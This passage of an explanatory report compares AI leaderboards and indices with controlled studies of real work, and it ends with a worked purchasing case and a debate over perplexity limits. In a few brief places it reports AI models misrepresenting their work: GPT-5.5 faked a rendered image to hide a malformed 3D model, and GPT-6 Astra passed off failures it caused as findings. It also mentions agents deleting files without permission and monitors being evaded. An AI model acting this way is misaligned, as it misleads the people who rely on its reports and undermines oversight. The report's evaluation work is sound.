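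By the time of the paper, the system had served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected over 11,000 choices. That is roughly one choice for every 400 suggestions, so the ranking reflects only the few cases in which a programmer accepted a suggestion. The ranking differed from those of existing evaluations. Chi and colleagues attributed the difference to the tasks, and found that preferences varied much more between kinds of task than between programming languages.

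This is stronger evidence about code completion than a chat vote, because the suggestion has to fit the code around it. But programmers choose within seconds, and they may later delete the line they accepted or find a bug in it. Showing both suggestions at once also hides differences in speed, because neither appears until the slower one is ready. In an ordinary editor, a slightly better completion may be useless if it arrives too late.

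### Votes on a borrowed computer

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A user chose a Windows or Ubuntu machine in the cloud, set it up with files, programs or websites, and described a task. Two unnamed agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, chose a winner or a tie, and judged whether each had done it correctly.

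After filtering, the study kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes on 12 agents. Of its 1,058 participants, 821 were paid workers from Prolific. They had to submit real computer tasks, but they were using a borrowed machine and may not have needed the results. This makes the setting less natural than Copilot Arena's, but it allows a much fairer comparison on long tasks. When three annotators independently labelled 100 recordings, their agreement was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, where 1 is perfect.

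Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" between their leaderboard and static benchmarks. The table compares the five agents for which they gave ranks on other tests. The first column is based on the ratings from their leaderboard. Of the other tests, OSWorld uses scripted desktop tasks and the remaining two use websites.

| Agent | Computer Agent Arena | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
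|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | No result | No result |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation with OSWorld is 0.9, because the two rankings differ only in the order of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5. The correlation is 0.2 with WebVoyager and 0.4 with Online-Mind2Web, each based on only four agents. The study's comparison chart ranks Operator above UI-TARS, but its leaderboard has them the other way round. Using the chart's order would change the correlations to 0.7 for OSWorld, 0.4 for WebVoyager and 0.2 for Online-Mind2Web. Calling the disagreement "striking" is fair for the website results but overstates it for desktop tasks, and results from so few agents can't establish how large the disagreement usually is.

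CoAct-1 shows a clearer gap between benchmark scores and users' judgments. This agent can write code and call tools as well as click on the screen, and its reported success rate on a verified version of OSWorld was 60.1%. Users judged it correct in 41.8% of their tasks, based on 110 votes, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical jobs but often used code where simple clicks would have worked better.

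Some of the difference between the two figures must come from the tasks. Users' instructions averaged about 17 words, and many left out a detail or had no single right result. "Make this presentation look better" is harder to score than "change the title to 24-point type". The recordings may also have hurt CoAct-1 in the preference votes, because they didn't show errors and actions outside the visible screen.

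Correctness was the main influence on users' preferences, which is more encouraging than some of the evidence from chat votes. When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the one that took fewer steps or finished faster. That may not hold in ordinary work, where people wait for an agent to finish a job they need instead of watching a recording.

Users cared about more than the final result. UI-TARS was correct in 49.9% of its tasks and Operator in 37.4%, but UI-TARS led by only 28 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes. Operator was good at asking for missing information, and agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This is a correlation, so a well-timed question may be more a sign of a capable agent than the reason people liked it. A benchmark that doesn't let agents ask questions can't measure how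 well they ask for missing information.

### What market share can and can't show

Paid usage also shows which models people choose. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, publishes rankings by the number of tokens each model processes. These choices are harder to dismiss than a click on a free website, because someone has put the model into a product or is paying for its output. But a model's share of tokens doesn't show how many people use it, how many tasks it completes or how satisfied its customers are.

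Long agent sessions can dominate a token count because a model usually processes the earlier conversation again on every turn. If a session grows steadily to a million tokens over 30 turns, the model processes about 15 million tokens in total, the same as 15,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. A few heavy coding users could therefore move a model up the ranking even if most people prefer another model.

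A model can also gain token share by using more tokens per task. Suppose two models each complete 1,000 identical tasks, but one uses three times as many tokens. That model would account for 75% of the tokens but only 50% of the completed tasks. If it cost a third as much per token, the two models would have equal shares of spending. All three figures are accurate, but only the count of completed tasks measures how much work each model did.

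Price affects the choice of model more directly. A company that sorts support emails may find that an expensive model gets 99% right and a cheap one 98.5%. It might reasonably send millions of emails to the cheap model and keep the expensive one for a few difficult complaints. The cheap model would then account for most of the company's usage even though the company considers it worse. A temporary free offer could have the same effect.

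Speed matters most when someone is waiting. A model that takes 20 seconds to suggest the next line of code will lose users to a weaker one that responds immediately, while a team that runs reports overnight may not care. A popularity ranking that combines both kinds of customer depends on how many of each there are.

Default settings can hide what people prefer. Suppose there are two models, and 60% of users keep the default, model A, without trying the other. The remaining 40% compare the two, and 70% of them choose model B. B then has only 28% of all users, even though most people who compared the models chose it. Habit can also hide preferences, since a company that has spent months adjusting its prompts and checks to one model may keep using it after a better one appears.

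OpenRouter's rankings are also probably more informative about developers who like to compare or combine models than about AI users in general. A business that uses only one company's models has less need for a service that connects to many, and use of ChatGPT through a subscription doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

Market share is more informative about quality when these other factors stay fixed. If a developer releases a new version at the same price and speed, and customers who try it keep returning to the old one, that is a good reason to look for a problem. A company could test this more rigorously by assigning new users different default models at random and measuring how many stay with each.

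Agent Arena assigns models randomly, which removes brand, price and habit from the choice but also means it can't show whether people would pay for the model they received. Arena reports that its router, Max, which selects a model for each job, matches the leading models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost than the top ones. Arena is judging its own product, so the figure needs an outside check. If it holds, many users could send part of their work to cheaper models without getting worse results, and a falling market share for the top-ranked model would not mean that its quality had declined.

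## What controlled studies of real work show

Agent Arena assigns models at random, but its users' clicks can't show whether a model saved them time. Researchers test this with trials in which some people work with a model and others work without AI or with a different model, then compare the time taken or the quality of the work. Most of these trials compare AI with no AI, so they are more useful for deciding whether to use a model than which one to use.

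### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known trial comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then estimated:

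change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed − 1

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

This result is a reason to be cautious about any ranking based on impressions. If experienced programmers can misjudge how AI affects their own work, an Arena vote after one answer is unlikely to be a good measure of time saved. But the programmers were comparing AI with no AI, and people may be better at telling which of two assistants helps them more.

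Becker and colleagues' design avoids a weakness of earlier field experiments, which found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. Those studies counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (changes submitted for review), all of which AI can increase without more work getting done. In Becker and colleagues' study, the programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. But they knew their projects unusually well, and the researchers stress that AI may help more in other settings. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five.

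The trial didn't compare models, because the programmers chose which ones to use. The models they used are also old. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 30 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
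| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI probably helps programmers more than it did in early 2025, but METR considers its new estimates unreliable. Many programmers stayed out of the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

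A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks on which it saves the most. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on two fifths of tasks and 10% on the rest, for an average of 30%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks with the 60% saving, the trial will find an average saving of only 22.5%.

The second trial can't isolate the effect of better models either. Programmers had also moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so both the model and the harness had changed. Some worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task took.

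Later evidence from METR is less controlled. In a METR survey (2026), people reported a median threefold speedup from AI and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers had been in 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers there. He assumed that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his estimate. The gains may well be real, but neither source compares one model with another.

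### Code that passes its tests but fails review

METR (2026) came closer to testing a ranking by comparing benchmark results with the judgement of software maintainers. It asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix.

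The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score a model could be expected to get. If the reviewers approved 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 problems. The maintainers would have accepted fixes for about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

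METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the benchmark's tests, although some of those tests reject correct fixes, as OpenAI found. METR checked fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work, and correcting for this barely changed the results. The larger limitation is that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a fix after a maintainer comments on it.

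The three newest models had almost the same test results, passing on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems. But METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. A team comparing only test scores would have seen little difference between the models, and might have spent more time fixing code if it had chosen GPT-5.

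Across the study's five models, the pass rate on the automated tests rose by about 28 points a year, while the adjusted acceptance rate rose by about 18, or 9.6 points a year more slowly. A 10-point gain on the benchmark therefore went with a rise of roughly 6 or 7 points in the adjusted acceptance rate, although the margin of error allows anything from about 3 to 10. Even this range may be too precise, because it is based on only five models. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

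### When the user is the weak point

The models in the maintainer study worked alone. A model that does well alone can still give poor results when someone has to explain a problem to it and act on the reply. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what kind of care to seek.

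| | Models alone, average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than those who used their usual sources. Some model users left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on the model's correct suggestions. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations between the models and simulated patients predicted these failures.

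This trial is unusually relevant to rankings because it assigned different models at random. All three groups identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, so switching to another of these models could not have closed the gap. A newer model that asks better questions might narrow it much more. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than someone reading about it.

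### Work judged by professionals

Other studies have no user working with the model and ask professionals to judge finished work. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 has since matched the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

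Epoch AI also noted that AI's economic effects remained muted, and took this as a sign that GDPval doesn't fully reflect real work. That is plausible, but slow adoption could also explain the muted effects, since companies need time to change how they work even when a model is good enough.

The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence that results depend on the kind of work. It contains 240 projects, which took freelancers a median of about 11.5 hours and paid a median of $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. By this standard, GPT-5.2, which had matched the experts on GDPval, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, animation or audio.

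The table combines the first results, from UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, with later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Manus is an agent that uses other companies' models.

| Model or agent | Results published | Success rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
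| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The 16.1% that Clark relayed for Fable 5 differs from this figure by less than one project. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is less likely to be due to chance, at 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 6.

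Some of the progress comes from the harness and the budget. The July tests gave the agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed. The budget was $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. A customer who spent $50 per project on each model might find a smaller difference between them.

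Human judges still matter for this kind of test. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge and set its threshold so that the overall success rate it gave four earlier models matched the rate from human judges. The model judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figures, although it still ranked the models well. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The composites that rely on model judges could likewise rank models in the right order but make their work look more finished than it is.

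Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models got one attempt at each task, with their own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a person's work.

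Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes, so the 65% figure doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. However, Epoch had removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

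Stewart reports that Astra scored 169 on the ECI that month and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but the two were roughly tied on eleven tasks from Epoch's own work. Eleven tasks are too few to show that a three-point lead makes no difference. The test did separate the leading models from open-weight models, which struggled even with well-defined tasks.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employer's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

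A model can lead a test of professional work overall and still be weak at part of that work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. The researchers chose the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, so the overall order might differ for a company whose work is more ordinary.

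These tests are closer to real use than a chat vote or an exam question, but they still leave out much of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expected progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In an office, much of the work may be finding out what the client wants, which figures are current and who has to approve the result.

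The judges also don't face the consequences of their decisions. An evaluator can approve a building plan without finding out whether a builder could use it, and METR's maintainers knew their approvals were hypothetical. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial worked under more realistic conditions because their changes went into projects they would continue to maintain.

### Do higher-ranked models help people more?

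Very few studies vary the model and measure how much people get done. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. The savings were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools. In Merali's earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time per task by about 12%.

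These results allow a very rough estimate of how much time a lead on the ECI saves. The best score has risen by roughly 7 to 14 points a year, depending on the period. If each year of progress cuts the time per task by 8%, a 5-point lead would save about 3% to 6% of that time. Merali's trial didn't measure this directly, so the true figure could easily be outside that range. There is no good way to do the same calculation for Arena scores.

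Savings that small are hard to detect in a trial. With 246 tasks, METR's 2025 estimate had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take roughly 3,400 tasks, and by the time a team finished them, newer models would probably have replaced the two it was comparing. This may be the main reason so few trials compare models directly.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of job activities. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many kinds of task rather than suddenly in a few. This makes it more likely that a model with a clearly higher index score is also better at a given piece of office writing or analysis, but it is weak evidence for comparing two models released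 around the same time.

Arena's text ranking looks less useful than the ECI for predicting results on freelance work. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were next to each other on it in November, but Fable 5 had completed 38 freelance projects and Opus 4.6 only 10. Opus 4.8, which ranked far below both, had completed 20. The newer models had a better harness, which explains some of the difference. Still, it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted this order from the Arena scores, whereas the ECI put Opus 4.8 ahead of Opus 4.6.

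### Where the gains get lost

A better model may fail to improve results because of the people using it, as the medical trial found, or because it helps with only part of the job. If coding takes up 40% of a programmer's week and a model makes it three times as fast, the week's work takes 27% less time. A model that makes coding six times as fast raises the saving only to 33%, because meetings, planning and review take as long as before.

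Long tasks can have the opposite effect, making a small difference between models matter more. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.5%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single chat answer. Over 200 steps, if one uncorrected error ruins the result, the first model succeeds 13% of the time and the second 37%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so length alone doesn't determine the outcome. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall on projects that had taken freelancers longer.

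Someone also has to check the work. If a failed attempt is useless and the check catches every failure, then:

expected time = time to write the request + time to check + chance of failure × time to do the task alone

Suppose a request takes 5 minutes to write. Model X succeeds 70% of the time, but its long answers take 25 minutes to check. Model Y succeeds 60% of the time, and its answers take 15 minutes to check.

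| Time to do the task alone | Expected time with model X | Expected time with model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 66 minutes | 68 minutes |

Model X would rank higher on a benchmark, but it is the better choice only for people who would need more than 100 minutes to do the task themselves. An expert who could do it in 30 minutes would lose time with either model. Something similar may have happened to the programmers in METR's first trial, who knew their projects so well that AI could save them little time.

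## Using a ranking to make a decision

If buyers use rankings only to draw up a shortlist and then test those models on their own work, they can avoid paying more for a higher-ranked model that saves them no time.

### Choosing a model

A buyer using a preference leaderboard should first convert the gap between two models' scores into an expected share of votes. With a 25-point lead, for example, the higher-ranked model should win about 54% of votes. The buyer should then compare the gap with its margin of error, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared margins. If those margins are 10 and 5 points, any lead below about 11 points may be due to chance. Composite scores don't convert into votes, so the buyer can only check the published ranges and see which tests produced the lead.

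The category closest to the buyer's work is usually more informative than the overall score. For example, the finance and accounting index from Artificial Analysis gives 30% of its weight to producing files for business projects and 25% to business knowledge. It leaves out the coding and science tests, which make up half of the general index. The healthcare index gives 15% to a test of long, fragmented patient records that the general index doesn't include.

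Next, the buyer should rule out any model that costs too much per task or takes too long. It helps to set both limits before looking at the scores, because a high price looks more reasonable when the model is ranked first.

The last step is a blind comparison of the two or three models that remain. Each model gets the same real tasks, with the settings and harness the buyer intends to use. Someone who would use the answers then compares them in shuffled order, without knowing which model wrote which. The buyer should decide in advance how many comparisons to run, since stopping as soon as one model is ahead makes a chance lead look like a real difference.

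### How many comparisons are enough

A comparison is decisive if the reviewer picks a winner. If two models are equally good, each should win half of the decisive comparisons, and over n of them the share has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% level, a model has to win a share at least 1.96 standard errors above 50% to count as better. For an 80% chance of passing that line, the true preference p has to be 0.84 of its own standard errors above it. Combining the two conditions gives:

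n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a 60% preference, this is (1.39 / 0.1)², or about 190.

| True preference | Same gap in Arena points | Decisive comparisons needed | Total needed if a quarter are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,040 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 260 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 | 110 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 60 |

In November, about 35 points separated first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard. Detecting a gap of that size takes 780 comparisons, so few companies could confirm the order with their own tests. They rarely need to, because such a small difference probably matters only at very large volumes.

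Small tests often miss real differences between models. With 50 decisive comparisons, a model has to win 32 to pass, and a model that people prefer 60% of the time would do that in only about one test in three. Adding reviewers doesn't fully solve this. Five people judging the same 40 tasks produce 200 verdicts, but the tasks may happen to suit one model.

### A worked case

Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to draft 1,000 financial reports a month, each about as demanding as a typical task in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model's score and running cost. The other two rows use the October figures from version 5.0, so small score differences may come from the version change.

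| Model at maximum effort | Index score | Cost per task | Cost of 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | $26,540 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | $10,040 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | $1,270 |

Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes per task on average and almost four minutes to begin its answer. That is fine for reports the firm runs overnight but would be too slow for customers waiting for answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Even if all 44 minutes were spent generating text, a task would still take about 18 minutes in this mode. The fast mode also doubles the price per token.

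A more expensive model is worth choosing if it prevents enough failures:

required drop in failure rate = extra cost per task / cost of one failure

Suppose an accountant takes an hour to redo a bad report, at a cost of $60. To justify its higher price, Fable 5.2 would have to fail on 28 fewer reports in every 100 than Opus 5.5, which is possible only if Opus fails on at least 28. Opus, in turn, would have to fail on 15 fewer than GPT-6.1 Sol. But if each failure cost $600, perhaps because it led to a wrong tax filing, Fable would need to fail on only 3 fewer reports in 100 than Opus. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similar view without the arithmetic: Fable isn't appreciably better than Opus for most purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks.

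If each failure costs $60, the firm can exclude Fable and compare Opus with Sol on 260 reports. Running both models would cost about $2,900. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each pair, the review would take 43 hours and cost another $2,600. Choosing Sol would save $8,770 a month, so the savings could cover the cost of the test in under three weeks.

The reviewers should also record whether the firm could use each report as it stands. They might prefer Opus 60% of the time even if both models' reports were nearly always acceptable, and a slightly better report may not be worth $8.77. If the reviewers' verdicts on the two models' versions differed for 30% of the reports, the firm could use 260 reports to estimate the difference in failure rates to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough for a threshold of 15 points but not for one of 3.

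### Tracking progress over years

Arena scores are a poor measure of long-term progress because they rate a model only against its competitors, and the voters, their prompts and the rules for counting votes all change. The Intelligence Index has a similar problem because its tests change. The ECI, which Epoch AI built to compare models across years, is better suited to measuring long-term progress. But its old scores can shift with each update, so anyone who cites a score should keep a dated copy of the full table.

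Subtracting a fixed amount from an index's old scores may not make them comparable with scores from a new version. When the Intelligence Index moved from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June 2026, the three models with published scores in both versions fell by 11.2, 11.8 and 7.5 points, so any single correction would have been wrong by at least two points for one or more of them. It is safer to start a new series and ask the index maker to rescore some older models on the new tests.

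A sudden rise can also come from a gradual change in the tests. Suppose models gain 20 points a year at coding and 5 at everything else. An index that gives coding half the weight rises by 12.5 points a year. If its maker adds coding tests until they carry 80% of the weight, the index rises by 17 points a year. Progress then appears to be 36% faster, although it hasn't sped up in any field. One check is to recompute the trend using only tests that were in the index throughout.

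A reader can also look at other measures. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the ECI's acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This is much better evidence than a bend in one index, but the measures aren't fully independent. Benchmark makers tend to write tests for whatever developers are improving, which could bend several trend lines at once.

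### Looking for acceleration in system cards

Anthropic has used a version of the ECI to look for a particular danger, AI that greatly speeds up the development of more AI. It introduced the method in April 2026 in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added internal benchmarks, which gave it about 300 models and hundreds of tests. It calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own best models over time and calculated:

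slope ratio = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. The range is wide because the lines were fitted to so few models.

Anthropic also notes that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score. It adds that AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable, because only a few models and tests link the internal data to the public data. To test the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models and found the ratio fairly stable. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

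The bend did not reveal its own cause. Anthropic's concern was that AI might be doubling the pace of progress, and it gave four reasons for concluding that this had not happened:

- Staff who had made the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them little help.
- The slope reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it could not show what that model would contribute.
- Staff reported becoming about four times as productive with the model, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if that gain were roughly ten times larger.
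- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be smaller on inspection.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits they are also the evidence it can least support in public. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated AI research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The index was useful mainly because it prompted those further checks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside AI companies.

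### Why a general score can't show that a model is safe

An average can hide a large change in one dangerous ability. Suppose an index averages 20 tests, one of which measures writing software exploits. A model that improves from 20% to 80% on that test gains only 3 points overall, and slightly worse results elsewhere could cancel that gain. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to do AI research was on the expected trend, but found that the model was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development. Anthropic judged biology separately and with less certainty, concluding that the model could help with known weapons but did not reach the threshold for new ones.

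Specialised indices are more useful for judging a particular ability. To examine Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in developing exploits. But the benchmarks mostly tested building exploits, and an attacker also has to find a weakness to exploit.

A model's capability does not determine how it will behave. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A general index could give both the same score. It also does not measure whether an agent will delete files without permission, so Arena measures such failures in its separate Alignment Index.

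A developer or regulator could still use a general score to decide when to require tests for specific dangers, such as whenever a model scores well above any that has already passed them. A low score should not exempt a model from these tests, because the model may be highly specialised or may have refused questions it could have answered.

### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's objections

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a capability measure to decide when developers should hold back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log P over the words or word fragments in a text, where P is the probability the model gave each one based on the text before it. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the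 model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects major new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

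Loss doesn't saturate as a set of exam questions does, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give a physics problem. But it describes a model after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason and use tools. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering how they train or evaluate a model, and a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The figures below come from the same summary.

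| Model | Loss after pretraining | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and ranks third. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose at 52% of the rate of the best open-weight scores, with a range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most, if the result also holds for closed models, but Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed.

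Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well overall but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 100, the first has a 23% lower loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. The choice of text also matters. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but OpenAI measured it on its own code. Training on more code of that kind could account for part of the drop.

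These are strong objections to using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think even an incomplete limit would be worth having if a competent third party checked for gaming. Their example of gaming is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's alternative combines measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research. That covers more of the danger, but developers would have to agree on three measures instead of one.

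### A checklist for auditors

An auditor of any leaderboard or index can work through these checks:

- Confirm that customers can get the exact model that the operator tested, with the same effort setting, instructions and harness.
- Ask how many versions each developer tried, and whether the published score includes results from before it chose one.
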